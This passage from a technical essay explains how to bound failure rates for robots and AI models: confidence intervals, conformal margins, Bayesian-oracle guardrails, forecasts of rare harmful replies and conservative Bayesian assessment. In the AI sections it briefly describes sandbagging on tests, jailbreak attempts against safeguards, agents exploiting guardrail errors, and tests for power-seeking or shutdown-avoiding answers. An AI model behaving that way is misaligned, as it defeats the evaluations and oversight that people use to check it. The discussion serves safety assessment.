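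Cleaveland and colleagues plot their intervals but don't state the widths in numbers. Anyone relying on the intervals would need those widths, because an interval from 0 to 1 would also have contained the true figure every time. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) likewise notes that in robot trials the widest possible interval is always correct but gives an assessor almost no information. Cleaveland and colleagues' result also covers only one car, one kind of obstacle and the simulator's images, so a bound for real roads would need detection rates from real cameras.

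### Success rates from robot trials

Trials can bound a learned policy's failure rate without a model of the robot, but recent evaluations use few. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports 20 trials per task on a real robot, and *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports 30. *DynamicManip* (2026) reports 100 per setting in simulation. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports ten per task, each with a newly generated and trained policy.

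| Evaluation and task | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *LLMs as MDP Designers*, any task with a perfect score | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| *SuperSuit*, picking and placing | 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% |
| *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding*, fitting a gear | 25 of 30 | 66% to 93% |
| *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding*, removing a lid | 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% |
| *DynamicManip*, picking from a moving belt | 85 of 100 | 77% to 91% |

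These are Wilson intervals, an approximation whose true confidence can fall slightly below 95%. For ten successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval allows a failure rate of up to 28%, while the exact method allows up to 31%. Cleaveland and colleagues chose the exact method because its confidence never falls below the stated level, which makes it the better choice for a safety claim.

The intervals also measure different things. Ten successes with ten newly trained policies are evidence about the training process, so a deployer who wants to use one of those policies still needs repeated trials of that policy. *SuperSuit*'s intervals describe policies from a single training run and don't show how much the result would vary across training runs.

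*SuperSuit* also tested three saved versions of each policy and reported the best, and acknowledges that this biases the rates upward. A policy with a true success rate of 70% has an 11% chance of succeeding in at least 17 of 20 trials. If three versions with that same rate are tested independently, the chance that at least one does this well is 29%. The tester can get a valid interval by choosing the best version and then running new trials on it.

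Errors in scoring can matter as much as the number of trials. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Those scenes were excluded, and every other success was checked on video.

*RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which still leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. Larger evaluations are not always more informative. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the RoboArena project ran thousands of trials at seven institutions but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

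Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that a test with early stopping needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods. But a more precise average progress score doesn't bound how often the robot does something dangerous.

Even a tight bound on task failure is a bound on harm only if every harmful trial counts as a failure. In the gear task, a trial succeeded if the gear stayed in place after the robot let go, so a trial in which the robot hit someone's hand could still have counted as a success.

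The failure rates in these evaluations are also far too high for any safety function. A robot that attempts 30 gears an hour and fails at one in six fails five times an hour. That rate may be acceptable if a failure only drops a gear and a certified stop keeps people out of reach, but not if the same policy has to prevent injuries.

### Conformal margins

A robot arm that works beside a person might predict where the person's hand will be in half a second and stay clear of that spot by some margin. Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. Suppose engineers record 99 separate hand movements and measure how far each prediction was from the hand's actual position. To cover 90% of new movements, they sort the errors and use the 90th smallest, say 12 cm. In general, with n past errors and a target share of 1 − α, they use the error at rank

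k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The method works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank by size. When it is added to the 99 old errors, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires no assumption about how the prediction method works or what distribution the errors follow. But the new movement must come from the same source as the recorded ones, so that the order in which they occur carries no information.

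The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 movements that the engineers might have recorded, as well as over new movements. Once they have recorded one set, the margin is fixed, and its true coverage may be higher or lower than 90%. If the errors are independent, about 46% of possible sets give a margin that covers less than 90% of new movements, and about 6% give one that covers less than 85%. An engineer who needs a claim about the margin from a single set can set it at the 95th smallest error instead, and can then be about 97% confident that it covers at least 90% of new movements.

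Like the pulse oximeter score, the guarantee averages over places and people. If the recordings come equally from ten rooms, a margin that covers 98% of movements in each of nine rooms and only 18% in the tenth still covers 90% overall.

If a robot makes ten predictions during each movement, a margin that covers 90% of single predictions may cover all ten in far fewer than 90% of movements. To cover 90% of movements, engineers can record the largest error in each of 99 movements and apply the method to those values.

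Very high coverage requires many recordings. With 99 errors, the method can guarantee at most 99% coverage, using the largest error as the margin. Guaranteeing 99.9% takes at least 999 errors. Coverage also isn't the probability of avoiding harm, because a hand outside the margin may still be nowhere near the arm. To get the probability of avoiding harm from coverage, engineers need the chance of contact when a prediction misses and a separate bound on contact that happens despite a correct prediction.

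### When the setting changes

Suppose trials support an upper bound of 5% on a robot's failure rate, and the robot then moves to a factory where 20% of its tasks involve shiny parts that nobody tested. If the other tasks match the tested mix, the failure rate could be as high as

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%.

The robot may do much better than that, but the original trials can't show it. Further trials on ordinary parts would reduce the total by at most 4 points, so the testers should spend their time on shiny ones.

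Results can differ greatly even between tasks that sound alike, so a deployer who uses one to predict another could be badly wrong. With 200 training demonstrations, the interval in *DynamicManip* was 77% to 91% for picking objects from a moving belt, but 45% to 64% for tapping moving objects.

A conformal margin can lose its guarantee even if the robot stays in the same room. People may reach closer to a robot once they have learned that it keeps its distance, so their movements no longer resemble the recorded ones. Engineers can check for this by measuring prediction errors after the robot starts work. If clearly more than 10% of the errors exceed the margin, they need to record new movements and reset the margin.

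## Bounding the harm an AI model may do

A general-purpose AI model has no single task on which engineers could count failures. One user asks it to repair a spreadsheet, another asks how to make a nerve agent, and a third lets it run a company's servers for a week. Developers therefore use several kinds of evidence, and not all of them provide an upper bound on harm.

| Evidence | What it limits | Direction |
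| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers get the model to show a dangerous ability | The ability | Lower bound |
| Random prompts from ordinary use draw no harmful reply | Average rate of harmful replies to such prompts | Upper bound |
| A forecast extends the worst results of a small test | Worst results in a larger deployment | Neither, because it is an estimate |
| The model answers many prompts repeatedly | Number of replies before the first unsafe one | Lower bound, which here is the cautious direction |
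| The most alarming plausible theory predicts an action's effects | Probability that the action does harm | Upper bound, under strong assumptions |

### From a demonstrated ability to a limit on it

Suppose a model completes 40 of 200 tasks that test whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 25%, but the bound applies only to tasks of this kind, attempted with the testers' prompts and tools. With a better prompt or some extra training, the same model might complete half of them, so the test result is a lower bound on the model's ability.

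Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that a test can show that a model is capable of bad behaviour, but a clean result doesn't show that the model is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which testers examined for months before users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

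To claim an upper bound, the developer must also assume a limit on how much better anyone else could do than the testers. If no user will get more than twice the testers' success rate, the testers' 25% gives an upper bound of 50%. The test can't establish that factor of two, so the developer needs separate evidence for it.

One source of evidence is the testers' effort. They should have at least as much skill, time and access as the people the developer is worried about, including the ability to retrain the model if outsiders can download it. It also helps to know whether more effort still raises the score. If successive doublings of effort raised the score from 10% to 15%, 18% and then 19%, the testers may be close to the model's limit. If the score went from 5% to 10% to 20%, they probably aren't.

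The developer must also argue that the test results reflect the model's full ability. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Dalrymple and colleagues consider sandbagging hard to rule out by testing, because the model may react to details that occur only in tests. Retraining the model to do well on the tasks is a partial check, but it can also fail.

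Finally, the tasks must be relevant to the harm. A model's failure is most reassuring when the task is easier than causing the harm and is a step that anyone would have to complete to cause it. Even then, the bound can stop holding if someone later finds a better prompt or connects the model to a new tool.

Companies' safety frameworks often tie safeguards to ability thresholds. Once a model clearly has a dangerous ability, the developer can no longer claim a low upper bound on the probability that it has that ability. The developer then has to bound the probability that the model does harm in use.

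### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that calculates an upper bound on the probability that each action an AI proposes will cause harm. The guardrail blocks the action if the bound is too high.

The calculation uses a list of theories. Each theory is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, and it gives a probability of harm for any action in any context. Every theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A theory's rescaled weight is its posterior.

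Take three theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The products add up to about 0.014, which is the average probability of harm. The guardrail instead picks the theory with the largest product, C, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the bound. The bound is therefore 0.9, which is more than 60 times the average and, if A is true, 900 times the true probability of harm.

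The method works if the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's posterior times its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory, so if its posterior is no larger, its probability of harm can't be smaller. Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the observations are independent and come from the same source, there is some number N such that the true theory has the highest posterior, and the bound therefore holds, after N or more observations.

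Nobody knows N, because it depends on which theory is true and how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.001, its only rival has a prior of 0.999, and the true theory assigns an observable event a 1% chance. The true theory's posterior probability will take about 490 observations on average to match the rival's if the rival assigns the event a 0.1% chance, and about 128,000 if the rival assigns it a 0.9% chance.

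Before N, the bound can be far too low. Suppose new data lower C's posterior from 0.01 to 0.004 and leave B's at 0.09. C's product is now 0.0036, less than B's 0.0045, so the guardrail switches to B and the bound drops from 0.9 to 0.05. If C is true, the probability of harm is still 0.9, which is 18 times the bound.

After N, however, the caution is unnecessary, because the theory with the highest posterior is then the true one and its probability of harm would be exactly right. The cautious choice is useful mainly before N, when the bound may well hold but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

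The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Otherwise the posteriors may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a fair coin produces the data, but the only theories on the list are that the coin is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. The requirement is hard to meet for a guardrail that has to cover everything an AI might do, because the list would have to include a complete and correct theory of the world.

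The theorem for independent data also requires that no two theories predict the same observations. Two theories might agree about everything in the data and disagree only about a catastrophe that has never happened. The theorem excludes such pairs, which no amount of data of that kind would tell apart.

### When the data are not independent

An AI's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent. Bengio and colleagues prove a second result for this case that doesn't require waiting for an unknown N. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of always staying at or above 0.005. The proof resembles the one for barrier certificates. One divided by the true theory's posterior is never negative and does not rise on average, so it is unlikely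 ever to become very large.

The guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is still plausible and use the highest probability of harm among them. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share α of the total for itself and all those above it. In the example, A's share is 1, B's is 0.09/0.99, or about 0.09, and C's is 0.01. The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − α/(prior of the true theory). With a prior of 0.1, the choice of α has these effects:

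| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Guaranteed probability that the bound always holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | A | 0.001 | None |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.005 | A, B and C | 0.9 | 95% |

The 95% confidence level applies to the histories that the true theory could produce. An assessor who fully trusted the prior would use the average, 0.014, for a single decision. The bound protects against a prior that gave the true theory too little weight, but the assessor still has to decide how small a weight to allow for.

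Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a small simulated game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and there are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. The options with the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

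With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that used the average probability of harm, sometimes with lower rewards and more deaths. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, so the guarantee applies only to very cautious settings.

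The acceptable risk per action also mattered. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.1 per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

Across all actions, the bound was at or above the true probability of harm more often than the theory guaranteed. But when α was large, it was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5. The good overall record came from safer actions. A regulator who saw only that record would not know that the bound can underestimate the risk of dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters most.

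### The guardrail as a source of error

No computer can work through every theory of the world, so a practical guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, along with the danger that the agent learns to exploit them. If the guardrail wrongly passes one in 1,000 harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

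Another worry is that the network might have aims of its own. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, proposes a "Scientist AI" that learns only to estimate probabilities. Its training gives it no incentive to influence events through its predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument for this design, in which a guardrail withholds any prediction that would raise the odds of harm too much.

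Unlike the 2024 paper, these theorems give an upper bound on the probability that training produces a predictor whose guarded use raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The odds are p/(1 − p), and adding 0.69 to their logarithm doubles them. Doubling the odds raises a probability of one in a million to about two in a million, but raises a probability of 10% to about 18%. A regulator who wants to limit the probability of harm would therefore also need to know that probability when the system never answers.

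### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio's guardrail is an example of guaranteed safe AI, a broader proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may show that a violation is impossible or put an upper bound on its probability. In the guardrail, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the check against the limit is the verifier.

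Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The ranking runs from having no world model, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have audited or derived from physics. Specifications range from the opinions of human judges to a complete formal account of what people want. A developer can mix levels, for example by modelling a sensor in detail and its human users loosely.

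They argue against relying on tests because tests always need strong assumptions. They describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the zero-failure formula, that record gives only 63% confidence in the claim. At 95% confidence, it supports a limit of three failures per million miles. Even that limit could become wrong if other drivers got used to such cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

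In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model leaves the developer with the problem of showing that the model matches the real world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson similarly argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* for extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

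Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.0001 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 10,000 steps justifies only about 37% confidence that the system stays safe throughout.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is enough to prove that a material with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that could happen, and possibly for things that couldn't.

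It is harder to say whether such a model can be sound and still narrow enough to give a useful bound. A model that assumed people might do anything at all would be sound, but almost any advice from a chatbot could then lead to harm, so the bound on the probability of harm would be close to 1. In the comments on Ammann's post, one critic asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and nobody there gave a worked answer.

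The proposal is more convincing for narrow tasks. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, described a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. A safety board decides what goes on the list, and the proof only has to show that the machine can't make anything else. That could limit one route to harm, but it doesn't provide a bound for a general-purpose model that also writes code and talks to people.

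Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the proposal since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train special ones for this work. Ammann published the programme's new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, with an initial focus on cybersecurity. According to the plan, timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI is now less likely than before.

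Ammann also notes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Making proofs easier to produce therefore doesn't resolve Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

### Forecasting rare replies

Testing a model by sampling its replies requires no theory of the world, but a small test can miss the rare prompts that cause much of the risk. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that draws a harmful reply once in 5,000 attempts would normally draw none in a small test, but its elicitation probability is still a warning.

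They measure how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) often follows a power law, so it shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in n. They fit this law to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

Suppose Q(100) is 0.0001 and Q(1,000) is 0.001. The size of the logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 0.0056 for 10,000 prompts, 0.02 for 100,000 and 0.054 for a million. The worst of a million prompts would then work about one time in 20, even though the worst prompt in the test almost never worked.

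Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000.

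The forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A valid 95% upper bound would be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts are estimates, not bounds. They were still much better than the simpler curve used for comparison, which was too low in 72% of cases. A developer could get closer to a bound by multiplying each forecast by a factor large enough to cover 95% of past errors, but with errors this large, the result would often be above 1 and therefore useless.

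The method did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up the model for a job and forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 for questions where no instructions in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases.

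### Replies before the first unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how many replies to a given prompt a model can generate before one is unsafe. A lower bound is the cautious choice for this number. If each reply independently has a 0.0001 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe reply comes after 10,000 on average, but a developer can count on only about 1,050 safe replies with 90% probability.

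The method first trains a program to predict this number from the prompt alone. It then checks the predictions on prompts not used in training and lowers them until at most about 10% are too high, much as conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors.

Checking a safe prompt may take thousands of replies, so Davidov and colleagues sample replies, up to the predicted number, for only some of the prompts. They weight each result by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection, so a result from a prompt with a one-in-four chance counts four times.

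The method was tested on 99,442 sentence openings that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to complete. An automatic classifier checked about 30 million completions for toxic language. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the result because it subtracts an allowance for chance, which grows with the largest weight any prompt can have. With the roughly 19,900 prompts used for the check, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the guarantee is about 87% if every prompt has a weight of 1 and about 72% if some weights can reach 10.

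Even if a full 90% of the bounds are correct, a service that let users request replies up to the bound on a million different prompts could produce something unsafe for as many as 100,000 of them. The 90% is also an average over all prompts. If the service allowed repeated replies only for the fifth of prompts with the highest bounds, all the errors could fall in that fifth, and half of its bounds would be wrong. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts in this way.

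The bound also inherits the classifier's mistakes, and it assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. It allows replies to the same prompt to depend on each other, which is useful for conversations. For AI agents that take long sequences of actions, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still lists estimating bounds from dependent records as an open problem.

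### Users who search for failures

A bound from ordinary prompts doesn't cover people who are trying to make the model fail. Suppose 10,000 random prompts draw no harmful reply, so the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.0003. If one use in 1,000 comes from someone with a prompt that always gets a harmful reply, the overall rate could be as high as 0.0013, and about three quarters of that would be deliberate.

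An attacker can succeed just by repeating a prompt. One that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of working at least once in 5,000. Attackers also learn from near misses and share what works, so a prompt that was one in a million during testing can become common within a day. Jones and colleagues study only attackers who don't adapt, and they leave changes in the mix of prompts to later work.

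The count of replies before an unsafe one also applies to attacks, where it is the number of attempts before the attacker succeeds. Davidov and colleagues allow each attempt to depend on the previous ones. But the bound would have to be based on attacks like those that will happen, and a new technique would invalidate it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

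A developer can limit the number of attempts more easily than the attackers' skill. If the service closes an account after 100 suspicious requests, and each has at most a 0.0001 chance of success, the chance of success per account is at most 1%. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still expect up to ten successes. The 0.0001 bound must also hold for the best attack that anyone will find. If the figure comes from the developer's own testers, it is only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, and the developer has to support it with the same kind of argument about effort and skill as for a test of dangerous abilities.

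## Discounting a bound for doubt about its assumptions

A developer may be fairly sure that no outsider will find a better attack than its own testers did, but it can rarely be certain. Engineers are in the same position when they assume that their test demands match real ones, or that the software judging the results misses no failures. An assessor might be 99% sure that a bound holds, but the risk calculation for a whole plant or vehicle usually takes only a single number, so there is nowhere to enter the remaining 1% of doubt.

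Bishop and colleagues saw this problem in the licensing of Sizewell B, where people seemed to reason that fairly high confidence in a pfd of 0.0001 made it safe to treat 0.001 as the true value. They asked whether "sufficiently confident" means "I can treat the number as if it were true", and concluded that it can, but only if the assessor has far less doubt than the word "confident" usually allows.

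### What 99% belief is worth

Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that the pfd is below y, and can't say anything more. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average pfd over everything the assessor considers possible. This average is highest if the pfd is as bad as the statement allows, which is y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure is therefore at most

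(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

This bound is attainable, meaning that some prior consistent with the assessor's statement reaches it. Lowering it therefore requires more beliefs or more evidence.

An assessor who is 99% sure that a pfd is below 0.001 can therefore use a figure no lower than 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 0.011. That is eleven times the bound, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To use 0.001, the assessor would need, for example, to be 99.91% sure that the pfd is below 0.0001, since the doubt of 0.0009 and the bound of 0.0001 add up to 0.001. A much tighter bound would barely reduce the confidence needed, since even an assessor who claimed that the system never fails would have to be 99.9% sure of it.

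Bloomfield and colleagues, who published an early form of this result, point out that using 0.00001 would require more than 99.999% confidence in an even stronger claim. They doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

Doubt about the assumptions is part of x. Suppose the assessor would be 99% sure of the 0.001 bound if all its assumptions held, and is 95% sure that they do. The assessor's overall confidence in the bound is then at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%, and the usable figure is about 0.06.

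The bound is this severe largely because the assessor has stated only one belief. Someone who starts from a uniform prior and then sees 4,602 demands without a failure is also 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.001. But that assessor has a full probability distribution for the pfd, which puts the chance of failure on the next demand at 1 in 4,604, or about 0.0002. The figure of 0.011 is about fifty times higher because it allows for every distribution consistent with being 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.001.

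### If the argument fails, the system may still be safe

The formula x + y − xy assumes that a system which breaks its bound fails every time. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) make a more general argument in *Probing the Improbable*, which is about very small risks of very large disasters. A calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound, so the total risk has two parts:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound) × (chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is not) × (chance that it is not).

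If an argument bounds the probability of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument fails and a 1% risk of disaster if it does, the total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. This is a hundred times the bound. Tightening the bound to one in a billion would lower the total by only about 1%, while halving the chance that the argument fails would almost halve it.

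The result depends heavily on the risk if the argument fails, as the table shows for a bound of one in a million.

| Risk if the argument fails | Total with 1% doubt | Total with 0.1% doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.000011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000020 | 0.0000011 |

Entering 1 in the first column would usually be a mistake, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If engineers discover that their oracle missed some failures, the system may be worse than they thought, but it probably doesn't fail every time. The right figure is the risk the assessor would assign to the system without the argument, perhaps from the record of similar systems. If there is no such record, the assessor has little basis for choosing 0.01 over 0.0001, and that choice changes the total by a factor of fifty.

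Bloomfield and colleagues mention a similar compromise, in which the assessor is sure that the bound is not wrong by more than a factor of 100. If the assessor is 99% confident in a bound of 0.0001, the usable figure is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0002, instead of the worst-case 0.0101. They warn that such a limit is harder to defend than the worst case.

### Twelve experts and a skewed belief

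Bloomfield and colleagues also collected some evidence on how experts' doubt is spread. The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels. Level 2 covers average pfds between 0.001 and 0.01, and level 1 between 0.01 and 0.1. Twelve experts from several European countries judged a safety function from a published nuclear case study. They heard a 20-minute presentation, individually asked for further information, saw the information the others had received, and then discussed their judgements.

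Three of the experts were doubters who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were together about 90% confident that it was at level 2 or better, but their beliefs gave an average pfd of 0.01, on the boundary with level 1. A small amount of belief in bad outcomes had pulled the average up. For example, if the favourable 90% of their belief averaged 0.002, the remaining 10% must have averaged about 0.08.

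The same thing happens in a simple model where belief about the pfd follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the most likely pfd is 0.003 and the assessor is 67% sure that it is below 0.01, the average pfd is 0.01. So an assessor whose best guess lies in the middle of level 2 may have to treat the system as level 1.

For 90% belief in a bound of 0.01, the worst-case formula gives 0.109, about eleven times the experts' average. The worst case was therefore much too severe for this group, although treating 0.01 as a comfortable upper limit would have been too lenient. One exercise with twelve people can't show how experts' doubts are usually distributed, and Bloomfield and colleagues use it only to argue that a skewed distribution is plausible. For claims that rest mainly on expert judgement and compliance with a standard, they still recommend heavy discounts, such as two levels (a factor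 of 100).

### Clean demands after the belief

Further testing quickly rules out the most extreme possibility, because a system that always fails can't get through even one demand. Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case after n failure-free demands. They prove that it is again a prior with only two points, with probability 1 − x on a pfd of y and probability x on some higher pfd, z. After the test, the weight of each point is its prior probability times its chance of producing the clean record. This gives a weight of u = (1 − x)(1 − y)^n for y and v = x(1 − z)^n for z. The chance of failure on the next demand is the weighted average

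(u × y + v × z) / (u + v),

and z is whatever value makes this largest. If z is close to 1, the system would almost certainly have failed during the test. If z is close to y, the system is nearly as good as claimed. The worst value lies in between, and after 50 clean demands it is about 0.02, the pfd of a system that fails about once in 50 demands.

The table gives the usable figure for an assessor who starts with a given degree of belief that the pfd is below 0.0005. In the last column, the assessor's 99% belief includes a 50% belief that the system has no faults.

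| Clean demands | 90% belief | 99% belief | 99% belief, including 50% in no faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

If the assessor has 99% belief in the claim, 50 demands without a failure lower the usable figure from 0.0105 to 0.00057. This test is very small compared with the 4,603 demands in the reactor example, but it is enough here because the assessor already had strong evidence for the claim and the test only has to rule out systems that are much worse than claimed.

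Without some prior belief that the system is fault-free, the figure can't fall below 0.0005, even after a billion demands without a failure. The worst-case prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at 0.0005, and testing can't move belief to lower values that started with none. Bishop and colleagues think a real expert would find this too conservative, since most people would take a very long clean record as evidence of a very low probability of failure on demand.

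An assessor could get past this limit by also stating a belief about some lower value, such as the probability that the pfd is below 0.00001. But experts are poor at judging such extreme probabilities. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable judging the chance that the system has no faults, because a simple design and a formal proof of correctness are direct evidence for it. This helps little with a large neural network, which nobody expects to be free of faults.

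### Prior belief and road miles

This use of partly stated beliefs and a worst-case prior is called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to RAND's question about automated vehicles. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND calculated that 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers.

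In the example, the manufacturer aims for a vehicle a hundred times safer than that. Before any road testing, the assessor has some belief that the manufacturer has succeeded, perhaps because engineers have thoroughly verified a simple backup system that can stop the car. The worst-case prior puts this belief exactly at the goal and the remaining belief just above the human rate. Every 100 million miles without a death then multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 2.9. The assessor needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure.

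| Belief in the goal before road testing | Miles without a death for 95% belief that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

So the conservative method can require far fewer miles than RAND's. It is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified, and it accepts the stated belief in full. An initial belief of 90% takes the place of about 200 million miles of driving. A regulator should therefore examine the evidence for the 90% as closely as the mileage record. The road miles also can't support a claim that the vehicle is better than its goal, for the same reason that the usable pfd above could not fall below 0.0005.

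A single death changes the comparison. An assessor with the uniform prior then needs 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90% belief that the vehicle meets its goal, because it allows for the possibility that a vehicle meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. If so, even one death is strong evidence that this vehicle does not meet it.

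Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much to discount evidence from another place. Suppose a vehicle has driven the required 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the manufacturer wants to use it in city B. If the assessor is certain that the vehicle is no more dangerous in B, no further driving is necessary. If the assessor is 99% sure, the vehicle must drive another 19 million miles in B without a death. At 80%, it must drive 170 million.

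The last figure is more than the 69 million miles that A needed because the assessor had a 90% belief that the vehicle met its goal in A, but for B stated only that it was probably no worse than A. If the evidence for the goal applies equally to B, the assessor should say so directly. Otherwise the method cannot use that knowledge.

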